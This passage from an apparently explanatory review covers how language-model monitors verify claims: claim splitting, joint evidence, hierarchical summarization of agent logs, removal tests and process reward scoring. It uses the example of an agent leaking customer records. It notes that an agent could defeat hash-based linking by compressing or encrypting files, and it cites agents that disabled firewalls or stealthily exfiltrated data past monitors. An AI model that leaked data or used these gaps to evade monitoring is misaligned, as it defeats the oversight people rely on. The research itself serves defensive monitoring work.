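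Further tests on the same families suggest that the plausible premises misled Qwen. When Liu and Zhao replaced them with irrelevant passages of the same length in the same positions, Qwen's acceptance of the invalid memories fell from 88.4 to 10.1 per cent when it judged them whole, and from 88.4 per cent to zero when it had the list. The replacements didn't change the distance between the passages, so distance can't explain the errors. Qwen also responded correctly to missing evidence. After Liu and Zhao deleted every passage that supported a valid memory, Qwen's acceptance of such memories fell from 98.6 to 11.6 per cent. When they inserted an explicit correction, it accepted only 1.4 per cent.

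A monitor like this would probably clear the agent in the records example if the log identified the uploaded file as a price list. But it could conclude that the agent leaked the records without enough evidence if the log showed the export, the upload and the barred firm but didn't identify the file. Those three facts make the leak plausible, and Qwen usually treated plausible premises as sufficient.

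Stronger models make a related mistake. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that fact-checking benchmarks usually make a claim false by changing its most prominent part, such as a number. A model can then succeed by checking only that part. The researchers instead wrote false claims whose most prominent part is supported while another part is contradicted.

To build each false claim, the researchers started with a true claim about a clinical trial, a table or a chart. GPT-5-mini wrote five facts readable directly from the source, three statements that each combined at least two of the facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of the statements. The researchers then had the model falsify one statement or conclusion and carry the change into the claim, leaving the five facts intact. One author checked all 685 candidates and kept 583. The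 table shows how many percentage points less accurate each model was at rejecting these claims than at rejecting ordinary false claims from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
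| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

Every model did worse on the new claims. Rewriting ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style made little difference, so the new claims' greater length was not the cause. A small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model checks carefully, because it may reject many claims whether they are true or false. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6 per cent of the true claims and GPT-5.4 only 55.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude models' small drops to this general tendency to reject claims.

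The next experiment tested whether the models failed to find the relevant facts or failed to combine them. In the first of four conditions, a model received only the claim and the source. In the second, it also received the five relevant facts, and accuracy stayed level on clinical trials, rose slightly on tables and fell on charts. In the third, it also received the statements that combined the facts, and accuracy rose. In the fourth, it also received the conclusions, and accuracy came close to its maximum on clinical trials and tables but only returned to its level in the first condition on charts.

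The second condition is good evidence that finding the facts was not the main difficulty. The third and fourth are harder to interpret. Each false claim came from falsifying one of the statements or conclusions, so a model given the originals could sometimes compare the claim with the sentence it was made from. That would make the task easier even if the model were no better at combining facts.

Instructions didn't remove the weakness. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash either to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, or to reject it only if the evidence contradicted it. They tried each instruction with and without asking the model to list the parts first. The strict instruction made the model reject more of the new false claims but also more true ones, and the lenient instruction did the reverse. Listing the parts strengthened the effect of either instruction. When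 the researchers plotted true claims accepted against false claims accepted, all these results lay on one curve, as did the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without special instructions. The instructions had moved the model's threshold for accepting claims without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind also mainly made it reject more claims.

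### A false part hidden among true ones

Splitting is more useful when the fault lies inside one of the parts. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives a pair of claims about APOE4, a variant of a human gene. In both, APOE4 increases the production of one protein and chemical changes in another. The true claim adds that APOE4 delays the degeneration of certain neurons, and the false claim adds that it causes this degeneration. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B accepted both claims when it judged them whole. When it judged the false claim in parts, it accepted the first two and rejected the third.

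The three parts are elements, and the decisive word "causes" is in just one of them, so no linking relation is lost. The combination rule still matters. Tran and colleagues first describe theirs as a majority vote and later as a rule that rejects the claim if any part is refuted. Only the second gives the right answer here, because two of the three parts are true and a majority vote would accept the claim.

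Splitting claims with CREDENCE raised accuracy on all five fact-checking datasets tested. The gain was 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, whose claims are mostly simple already, 1.1 on PubHealth, 2.1 on CovidFact, 15.9 on LIAR-PLUS and 25.8 on SciFact. The APOE4 pair comes from SciFact, but claims like it probably don't account for the whole gain there, since only 12 per cent of the SciFact claims join distinct assertions with a conjunction. The sample also contained 64 true claims and 124 false ones, so answering "false" every time would have been right in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for the model without splitting. Part of the gain may come from rejecting a claim whenever any part fails, which produces more rejections.

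### How many parts, and with which evidence

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether splitting claims helps. In 2024, Hu and colleagues investigated why and found that splitting tended to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. With FActScore's method of splitting, the weaker verifier, AlignScore, rose from 54.8 to 56.9 per cent, while the stronger one, MiniCheck, fell from 80.0 to 71.1 per cent.

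Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e).

Here A is the verifier's accuracy on the parts or on the whole claim, e is the error from searching for evidence once, and E is the error from splitting the claim and searching separately for every part. Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. For a weak verifier that is right about 70 per cent of whole claims and 90 per cent of parts, splitting raises the result from 0.665 to 0.765. For a strong verifier that is right about 90 per cent of whole claims and 95 per cent of parts, splitting lowers it from 0.855 to about 0.81. The formula is a rough guide because it has no term for the combination rule.

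One experiment on this trade-off used 3,000 purpose-made texts of one to nine sentences, each of which GPT-4o split into a set number of parts. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Some of the harm came from errors in the splitting. In another test, having a model find and correct the errors in FActScore's splits raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0 per cent, slightly above its 65.3 per cent without splitting.

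Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to split claims into parts that suited its verifier. The training rewarded the model when the verifier reached confident, correct verdicts and when a second model judged the parts well formed. Before splitting, the model also had to identify causal, temporal and other relations that the parts needed to preserve. Across six test settings, this method averaged an F1 of 71.8 per cent with about 8 parts per text, while FActScore's method averaged 65.5 per cent with about 23.

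This shows that one way of splitting is better than another, but Magomere and colleagues did not test a check without any splitting. The nearest comparison is an earlier system that used other models and produced only 1.7 parts on average. It reached 65.9 per cent overall, but among the longest texts it caught only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones. When the new model was rewarded only for the verifier's results, it learned to split less, and on a dataset unlike its training data it did worse than before training.

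Each part of a claim also needs the right evidence. Akhter and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 399 rumours from Twitter, along with news reports published around the same time. Human annotators had judged each part of a rumour and marked the sentences relevant to it. The researchers then varied what the model received before it gave a verdict on the whole rumour.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
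| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with Qwen's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with Qwen's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

The clear improvement, to 0.627, required people to find the evidence for each part and judge that part, both of which are difficult. Splitting did considerable harm when Qwen judged the parts and nobody had sorted the evidence. On a larger dataset without matched evidence or verdicts for the parts, it lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

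Akhter and colleagues also found a benefit in leaving some parts undecided. They replaced Qwen's verdicts with those of a smaller neural network, which was clearly worse at judging parts. With matched evidence, F1 for whole rumours was 0.584, nearly as high as with Qwen's verdicts. The smaller network marked 35 per cent of the parts as unverified, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen, and Akhter and colleagues argue that an unverified part misleads the final judge less than a wrong verdict. Results with the smaller network varied widely between runs, so the near-tie is weak evidence, but it suggests a practical reason to distinguish missing evidence from evidence against a claim.

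More checks can also cause a verifier to reject valid claims. Liu and Zhao took memories that the evidence supported and asked the verifier to check additional true requirements drawn from other memories of the same conversation. With four extra requirements, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent, and Llama's fell from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent. Qwen's barely changed, from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent, although its scores fell for almost every memory. Its scores had started so far above the threshold that few fell below it, and with a stricter threshold Qwen might have rejected far more.

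Liu and Zhao attribute the fall to noise that builds up with each additional check. Missing evidence may be a simpler cause as well. They added requirements without adding evidence, so the verifier's passages may not have covered every requirement, in which case it was partly right to reject the longer list. An oversight system could create the same problem by giving a monitor a long checklist and only part of the log.

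### Agreements, conflicts and the effect of thresholds

The studies agree most clearly that very fine splitting works poorly. FActScore's method did no better than guessing on the reordered stories. It also lowered the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' stronger verifiers, and it did worse than more selective splitting in experiments by Magomere and colleagues and by Tran and colleagues. In the comparisons that isolated a relation, Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini also all did worse with separate facts than with the whole text.

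The experiments conflict on whether splitting a claim works better than judging it whole. Tran and colleagues found gains on every dataset, while Hu and colleagues and Akhter and colleagues found gains only under certain conditions. The kind of fault probably explains some of this difference, since a false element can still be detected after a claim is split, but a missing relation between elements usually can't. Liu and Zhao's own results also conflict. In a separate test with 235 items, they gave Qwen a correct split and the correct evidence, and it caught 55.5 per cent of unsupported memories when checking claim by claim but only 29.2 per cent when judging them whole, the reverse of their main result. Errors in splitting and in selecting evidence may therefore explain some of the poor results for splitting in other experiments.

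The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice between formats. Liu and Zhao tried nine prompts for each format and kept the best. With the default prompts, Qwen scored 12.8 when it judged whole memories, 28.8 with a list of requirements and 37.6 with questions about who did what to whom. With the best prompts, it scored 46.2, 47.2 and 48.1. On Llama, the question format fell from first place to last when the best prompts replaced the defaults. Only claim-by-claim checking still scored clearly lower than the other formats with its best prompt.

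Thresholds matter as much. Before its threshold was tuned, Qwen accepted 96 to 99 per cent of the unsupported memories in a set that agents had written, so Liu and Zhao chose a threshold using other conversations. They couldn't do the same for Gemma and Llama because nearly all of those models' scores were close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold will have little effect on such a model, but a designer can change the prompt or the format instead.

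In that set, 39 of the 201 memories supported by their cited passages needed several passages together. The set also contained natural examples of false combinations. In one conversation, a man named Tim said he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had played the piano for about four months. The agent recorded that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months.

The three models accepted 59 to 90 per cent of the 78 unsupported memories, depending on the model and the format. With the same evidence, adding a list of requirements reduced the number accepted by 14 for Gemma, but by only three for Qwen and one for Llama. Accepting a bad memory and rejecting a valid one both led to later failures. When Liu and Zhao replaced a model's correct memory with a distorted one, its failure rate on questions affected by the distortion rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing a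 valid memory raised the failure rate on questions that depended on it by 93 to 99.5 points.

GPT-5.4 is the most capable model in any of these experiments, and developers have since released stronger ones. It dropped 2 to 5 points on the claims with a hidden contradiction, much less than most other models, so newer models may do better still. On charts, though, it also rejected 44 per cent of the true claims, so a model that accepts fewer false claims would be an improvement only if it also rejected fewer true ones.

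## Examining premises together

The most direct way to detect joint support is to show a monitor several premises at once and ask whether together they support the claim. The monitor can then return a high score even when each premise alone scores close to zero. The difficulties are choosing which premises to show together and making sure the verdict depends on the right evidence.

### How much a group adds

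Let f(S) be the support score that a monitor gives the claim when it sees the group of premises S. In the records example, f(A) = 0.05, f(B) = 0.05 and f(C) = 0.04. The table adds invented scores for the other groups.

| Premises shown | Support score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A and B (export, upload) | 0.15 |
| A and C (export, ownership of server S) | 0.09 |
| B and C (upload, ownership of server S) | 0.20 |
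| A, B and C | 0.70 |

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of models, gives the standard measure of how much a pair adds beyond its members:

I(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

Each of the first three terms includes the score the monitor gives without evidence. Subtracting f(A) and f(B) removes that score twice, so the last term adds it back once. The interaction is 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 for the export and the upload, and 0.11 for the upload and the server's ownership. It is zero for the export and the ownership, because nothing connects an export to a server that the agent may never have used.

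The same idea works for larger groups. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) uses a formula called the Möbius transform, which alternately adds and subtracts the scores of all the smaller groups:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over every group T within S.

For the three premises, this gives 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.09 − 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.40. Single premises therefore contribute 0.14 of the total score of 0.70, pairs contribute 0.16, and the remaining 0.40 appears only when the monitor sees all three.

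Two premises can also interact more strongly once a third is known. *Faith-Shap* (2022) measures this with the discrete derivative. Given C, the interaction of the export and the upload is 0.70 − 0.09 − 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.45, nine times its value without C. Testing only the export with the upload would therefore give little reason to look further.

A negative interaction usually means that pieces of evidence overlap. Two copies of one network capture might score 0.7 each and 0.7 together, giving an interaction of −0.7. But the sign also depends on the scale used for f. Suppose a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and each of two unrelated reports multiplies the odds by ten. One report raises the chance to about 9 per cent and both raise it to about 50 per cent. If f is the probability, the interaction is 0.50 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.33. If f is the logarithm of the odds, it is zero.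 A designer using the measure to find linked premises should therefore prefer the log-odds scale.

A joint check requires no weights and doesn't assume that the premises are independent. However, the monitor then has to account for any dependence between them, such as when A and B come from the same log. It also needs an option such as "not enough evidence", or it may treat a lost log as a clean one.

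If the monitor reads only sentences A, B and C, the score is 0.70 in both versions of the example. To tell the versions apart, the monitor needs the underlying log entries, which may include a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Matching hashes for the exported and uploaded files might raise the score to 0.98, and different hashes might lower it to 0.02. Without the hashes, a score of 0.70 justifies inspecting the files but is a poor basis for a verdict.

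### The number of possible groups

A log with 50 entries contains 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four. At one second per check, checking the triples alone would take almost five and a half hours. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise 196 false alarms.

Reading the whole log in one check takes far less compute, if the log fits into the monitor's input. But Qwen often accepted false combinations in scattered evidence, which is a reason not to rely on one such verdict. A reviewer also needs to know which entries produced the verdict.

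*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the influential combinations without listing them all. The method hides different selections of words, sentences or documents from a language model and records how the output changes. It then works out which combinations explain the changes, assuming that only a few matter. In a film review that says an actor "never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as a pair, whereas some methods give each word its own score. On questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the combinations it found agreed with the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

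With 100 inputs and combinations of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that an important combination contains important smaller ones. On film reviews and image captions, when one member was dropped from an important combination, the remaining combination was also important over 80 per cent of the time. The paper's largest sampling budget is 8n log₂ n runs for n inputs, or about 2,260 for a log of 50 entries.

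This assumption suits the records example better than the single scores suggest. Adding A when no other premises are present raises the score by only 0.05, but adding it to B and C raises it by 0.50. The average increase over all four selections of the other premises is 0.175, so A stands out when the method hides entries at random. The assumption can fail when entries reverse each other's meaning, as two negatives do, because the average effect of each may then be zero. Both methods also show only what changed the model's output, not whether the model was right to respond to it.

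### Minimal evidence groups

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, search for the smallest groups of evidence that fully support a claim. Their method builds such groups from the bottom up:

1. A language model labels each piece of evidence as giving full, partial or no support.
2. If any piece gives full support, the search ends and returns every such piece.
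3. Otherwise, the system discards the pieces that give no support and merges those that give partial support into pairs, leaving out pairs that the model considers redundant.
4. The model labels the merged groups in the same way, and the system continues with larger groups until one gives full support or the groups reach a size limit.

Finding a minimal evidence group resembles set cover, a classic computer science problem. Suppose a claim has four parts. One entry establishes parts 1 and 2, another establishes 2 and 3, and a third establishes 3 and 4. The first and third entries form the smallest group that covers the whole claim. Li and colleagues show that any set-cover problem can be rewritten as a search for a minimal evidence group. The search is therefore NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

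The method was tested with PaLM-2L, a 2023 Google model, on claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) and biomedical papers (SciFact). The table shows how often the proposed group exactly matched one a human annotator chose.

| Method | WiCE | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to select the group directly | 45.6% | 24.3% |
| Judge pieces singly, then pool those with partial support | 56.8% | 47.9% |
| Merge and recheck groups step by step | 64.0% | 59.1% |

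Step-by-step merging gained 18.4 and 34.8 percentage points over asking directly, but only 7.2 and 11.2 points over judging pieces singly. Few claims in the test needed several sentences together to support them, since the smallest human-chosen groups on WiCE averaged 1.31 sentences. Merging also depends on the model recognising partial support, and on SciFact it recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the partially supporting groups. Li and colleagues consider the worst-case running time too long for a production system and recommend the method for building datasets.

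The comparison with set cover is also limited. In a set-cover problem, a group covers only what its members cover separately, but entries can establish the linking relation jointly. If the export entry and the upload entry each record a hash, the two together establish that the files are the same, which neither entry establishes alone.

The wording of the first question can determine whether the search succeeds. If a monitor checks whether an entry establishes part of the claim, it may keep the export. If it rates how strongly the entry suggests a leak, it will probably label A, B and C as giving no support, and the system will discard all three before pairing any of them.

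### What a first screen discards

Any quick screen that checks premises one at a time carries this risk. For WiCE, Li and colleagues first removed every sentence that shared no word stem with the claim. This eliminated 55.6 per cent of the sentences and affected 6.7 per cent of the human-chosen groups, a small loss for the time saved. The loss could be much larger with activity logs. An entry for a transfer to a numbered address may share no words with the claim "sent customer records to an outside firm".

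Keeping 15 of 50 entries cuts the number of triples from 19,600 to 455, but a joint check needs every member of the group. If a screen keeps each necessary entry 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all three only 73 per cent of the time. A screen based on support scores does far worse in the records example, where any threshold above 0.05 removes the whole case. Such a screen is reasonable only when pieces of evidence give separate support, or when at least one necessary entry looks suspicious on its own and the system then retrieves everything connected with it.

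Instead of judging each entry alone, a system can group entries that share a file, account or server. If 50 entries fall into ten groups of five, the system has only 100 triples to check within the groups. In the records example, the upload and the ownership record share server S. In version 1, the export and the upload also share a file, if the log identifies files by their hashes. The export and the ownership record have nothing in common, so the system has to connect them through the upload. In version 2, the export and the upload involve different files, so grouping by file keeps them apart.

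The choice of entity determines which log entries are grouped together. The agent's own account appears in every entry of its log, so grouping by account would put all 50 entries together. Grouping by file hash still links entries after a file is renamed, but an agent could break that link by compressing or encrypting the file, which changes the hash.

### Summaries built in layers

Some harm appears only across many interactions, too many for a monitor to read in full. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method in more detail. A model first summarizes each interaction, recording the user's intent and any real-world effects. An interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and its summary a few hundred. Hundreds of summaries then fit into one prompt,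 and the model writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions so that human reviewers can check the originals. Fifty interactions take 51 calls to a model, one for each summary and one for the report.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98 per cent sufficiently complete. But a person who reads one interaction can't always tell which details will matter later. A file's hash looks trivial in a summary of an export, but becomes decisive when the same hash appears in an upload. A designer could require every summary to copy hashes, accounts and server addresses exactly.

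Checking a conclusion only against summaries is also risky. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) tested a method that compressed source texts to about 8 per cent of their length before a model answered questions from them. An automatic checker found 17 per cent of the claims in the answers unsupported when it used the summaries, but 88 per cent when it used passages recovered from the sources. Failures to find the right passage may explain part of the difference, since the same model recovered the passages and scored the claims, without calibration against human judgments. The result is still a good reason for reviewers to open the cited interactions.

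An outside test found that layered summaries helped but did not make monitoring reliable. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, 2025) had agents carry out harmful tasks such as disabling firewalls and leaking confidential data. Their basic monitor judged each step and called a task malicious if any step raised an alarm, which amounts to taking the maximum. Average accuracy was 77 per cent. Layered summaries improved performance by up to 13 per cent, and the newer of two Claude monitors gained more. The researchers measured only the share of malicious tasks caught, so their results don't show whether the summaries caused more false alarms.

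One of their cases resembles the records example. An agent copied pictures to an upload folder so that somebody could steal them later. A monitor given only the commands found nothing wrong, while one also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning raised an alarm. But the instruction was an explicit request for a stealthy, unauthorised transfer, so the second monitor had little need to infer the purpose from the actions.

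### Writing the claim as a formula

A system can also judge premises separately and combine them with a logical formula, as *TRUST Agents* does. Simulated fact-checkers with different outlooks, such as a "strict legalist" and a "causal skeptic", vote on each part of the formula, and a program evaluates the result. Each part can be true, false or uncertain. When the parts are joined by "and", the claim is uncertain if at least one part is uncertain and none is false.

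The formula "A and B and C" is true in both versions of the records example, so it fails in version 2. "A and B and C and L", where L is the linking relation, is true in version 1 and false in version 2. If nobody has compared the files, the result is "uncertain", which keeps missing evidence apart from evidence against the claim. A formula can include other routes as well:

C and ((A and B and L) or D),

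where D means that the agent copied customer records straight from the database to server S. Formulas can even express the encryption rule that defeated the Choquet integral: a transfer is a breach if it is outside and unencrypted, or inside and encrypted. Unlike graphical models of evidence, though, a formula of this kind has no place for degrees of belief.

Logical connectives can't supply a missing relation. TRUST Agents rewrites "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q", so the statement "if the government introduced the policy, unemployment fell" counts as true if the government never introduced the policy. For a claim that one event caused another, the formula has to include the causal relation as a separate part. The system also falls back on a majority vote when it can't interpret the formula. In version 2, that vote would accept the claim, because A, B and C are true and only L is false.

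On LIAR, a collection of short political statements, TRUST Agents answered "uncertain" in about 82 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 70 per cent for a version without the formula and the panel of fact-checkers. The full system was right 49.5 per cent of the time if "uncertain" counted as false and 52 per cent if it counted as true. BERT, a much older language model trained on the same kind of statements, reached 65.2 per cent. The paper attributes the abstentions mainly to missing evidence, so these results are weak evidence for or against using formulas. But the extra steps did not compensate for poor evidence, and they made the system slower.

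A model that writes the formula before seeing the log will probably leave out L. It would be safer to collect the relevant entries first and then ask what else must be true for them to prove the claim. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar order for statements that require inference. A model gathers supporting facts, lists them as numbered premises and writes out the steps to a conclusion. A model then checks each step. Two small models check the statements that the source directly supports or contradicts.

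Across five datasets, this division reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.6 per cent. Treating every statement as an inference reached 72.6 per cent and used more resources, while treating every statement as directly checkable reached 67.2 per cent. But the first model may add common knowledge that nobody verifies, which could introduce an unsupported link into the argument.

### Keeping context attached to each fact

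Splitting can preserve some relations if each fact keeps its context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" can have one qualifier for the year 2026 and another that excludes the overseas departments. In the records example, "the agent uploaded a file" could have qualifiers for the time, the destination and the file's source. If the source qualifier is the 14:02 export, a monitor can mark it as wrong in version 2.

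This works only if the text states the relation. In the log, the export and the upload are separate entries, and no entry identifies the uploaded file as the exported one. The result also depends on the combination rule. TriQua's factuality score is the share of units that are supported. The basic fact counts as one unit, and so does each qualifier. In version 2, the upload has three correct units and one wrong one, so it scores 0.75. For yes-or-no verdicts, the system can instead reject the whole claim when any fact fails, which gives the right answer here.

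Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua with other ways of splitting claims, and with no splitting, on short claims that came with their evidence. The table shows F1 scores for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model.

| What the model judged | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Facts with qualifiers (TriQua) | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Separate sentences that keep some context | 83.6% | 82.5% |
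| Facts without qualifiers | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Qualifiers recovered much of what splitting had lost, especially with the larger model, but judging the whole claim still worked best overall. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that splitting can harm strong verifiers. On claims that require several documents, separate sentences also did slightly better than TriQua. TriQua's main weakness was rejecting supported claims, because it rejected a whole claim if any part failed. Splitting may also help a system search for evidence. The experiment did not test this because it supplied the evidence, which favoured whole-claim judgment.

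### The removal test

A joint verdict should change when the evidence for it disappears. Liu and Zhao use this principle to test verifiers, and their procedure can serve as a routine check on a monitor:

1. Record the verdict with all the evidence present.
2. Delete every group of entries that would be sufficient to establish the claim. An acceptance should become a rejection.
3. Restore those entries and delete only redundant evidence, leaving at least one sufficient group. The verdict should stay the same.
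4. Add an explicit correction, such as a record that identifies the uploaded file as a price list. An acceptance should become a rejection.
5. For a false claim that the monitor accepted, replace the plausible premises with irrelevant text of the same length in the same positions. If the monitor now rejects the claim, the plausible premises had misled it.

In the records example, the joint score of 0.70 falls to 0.20 without A, 0.09 without B and 0.15 without C. Deleting one entry at a time therefore reveals joint support that scoring each entry alone misses. For a log of 50 entries, this takes only 51 checks, one on the full log and one for each deletion.

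Deleting one item at a time fails when the log contains more than one sufficient group. Suppose a network capture that shows customer names leaving the company is also enough to establish the claim. Deleting the capture leaves A, B and C, and deleting A leaves the capture, so the verdict changes only if both are deleted. The second step therefore removes every sufficient group, although finding them all can require the search that the test was meant to avoid.

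A monitor can also detect missing support and still be wrong, as Qwen was when it accepted false combinations of plausible facts. In the records example, the most revealing test is therefore to remove the evidence that the two files are the same. With matching hashes, the score is 0.98. Without any hashes, it is still 0.70, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the claim without that evidence. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this, but the monitor might score another plausible case above 0.9. It is more dependable to treat the joint score as a reason to compare the files, and to accept the claim by this route only if they match.

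## Chains of steps: multiplication, process rewards and debate

Comparing the files adds a fourth step to the case against the agent, and every extra step is another chance of error. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all the steps in an argument are sound:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

If each of twenty steps is 95 per cent likely to be sound given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all twenty are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance drops below one half at the fourteenth step. For all twenty to be sound 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

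As in the example of George and the icy roads, the conclusion can still be true if a step fails. If the conclusion of the twenty-step argument is true in 30 per cent of cases where at least one step fails, its overall chance of being true is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.3, or about 55 per cent.

### Scores that ignore earlier steps

The chain rule multiplies the probabilities that each step is right given that the earlier steps are right, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. Multiplying a monitor's scores can give the wrong answer if the scores aren't conditional in this way. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of misreading a price in the first line of a calculation, and the next nine lines use that price without any new mistakes. A monitor that estimates the chance that each line's figure is right gives all ten lines 0.8. The whole calculation also has a 0.8 chance of being right,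 but the product of the scores is about 0.11 because it counts the same possible misreading ten times.

Unconditional scores can also make the product too high. If one step assumes that a file is a back-up and a later step assumes that it is a price list, each might score 0.5. The product is 0.25, but the two assumptions can't both be true. A designer can avoid both errors by asking the monitor how likely each step is to be right, assuming that every earlier step is right.

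In the records example, premises A and B come from the same log, so B might deserve a probability of 0.98 given A. The chance that A, B and C all hold is then 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.71. If the monitor compares the files and gives the linking relation 0.98 in version 1 and 0.02 in version 2, the products are 0.69 and 0.01. Multiplication can therefore handle joint support if someone has made the linking relation a step. It needs only one number per step, but it doesn't distinguish missing evidence from evidence against the claim. A score of 0.5 for the upload halves the result whether the log is lost or contains evenly balanced evidence.

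### Rules for scoring a whole solution

A process reward model scores each step of another model's reasoning, usually in mathematics. Developers often use one to choose between attempts. For example, a model tries the same problem eight times, and the system returns the answer from the attempt with the highest overall score. The system has to combine the step scores to get that overall score.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines three common rules for combining step scores: the minimum, the average and last-step scoring, which uses only the final step's score. Other systems multiply all the scores or take their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. The table applies the five rules to three invented solutions.

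| Rule | X: 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 | Y: four steps of 0.80 | Z: twelve steps of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Last-step scoring ranks X first despite its doubtful third step. The product ranks Y first, and the other three rules rank Z first. The product penalises Z for its length, which makes sense if twelve slightly doubtful steps offer more chances of error than four, but less if Z merely spreads the same reasoning over more lines. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it is not the probability that a solution is free of errors, since it is still 0.95 for twenty steps scored 0.95 each.

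### What a step score estimates

The best rule also depends on how the developers labelled the training data. Human annotators, or a language model acting as a judge, can mark each step as right or wrong. Monte Carlo labelling avoids this work by having a model complete the solution several times from a given step. The label is the share of completions that reach the known right answer, so if six of eight succeed, the label is 0.75. Some developers then convert such labels to a yes or no.

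Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that these two kinds of label need different rules. They recommend the product or the minimum for scores that estimate whether a step is correct. A Monte Carlo score instead estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last score already reflects the whole solution. For example, a correct solution to a hard problem might score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The last score is 1.0, but the minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.06.

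To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of problems for which each reward model selected a correct answer.

| Reward model | Source of labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
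| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

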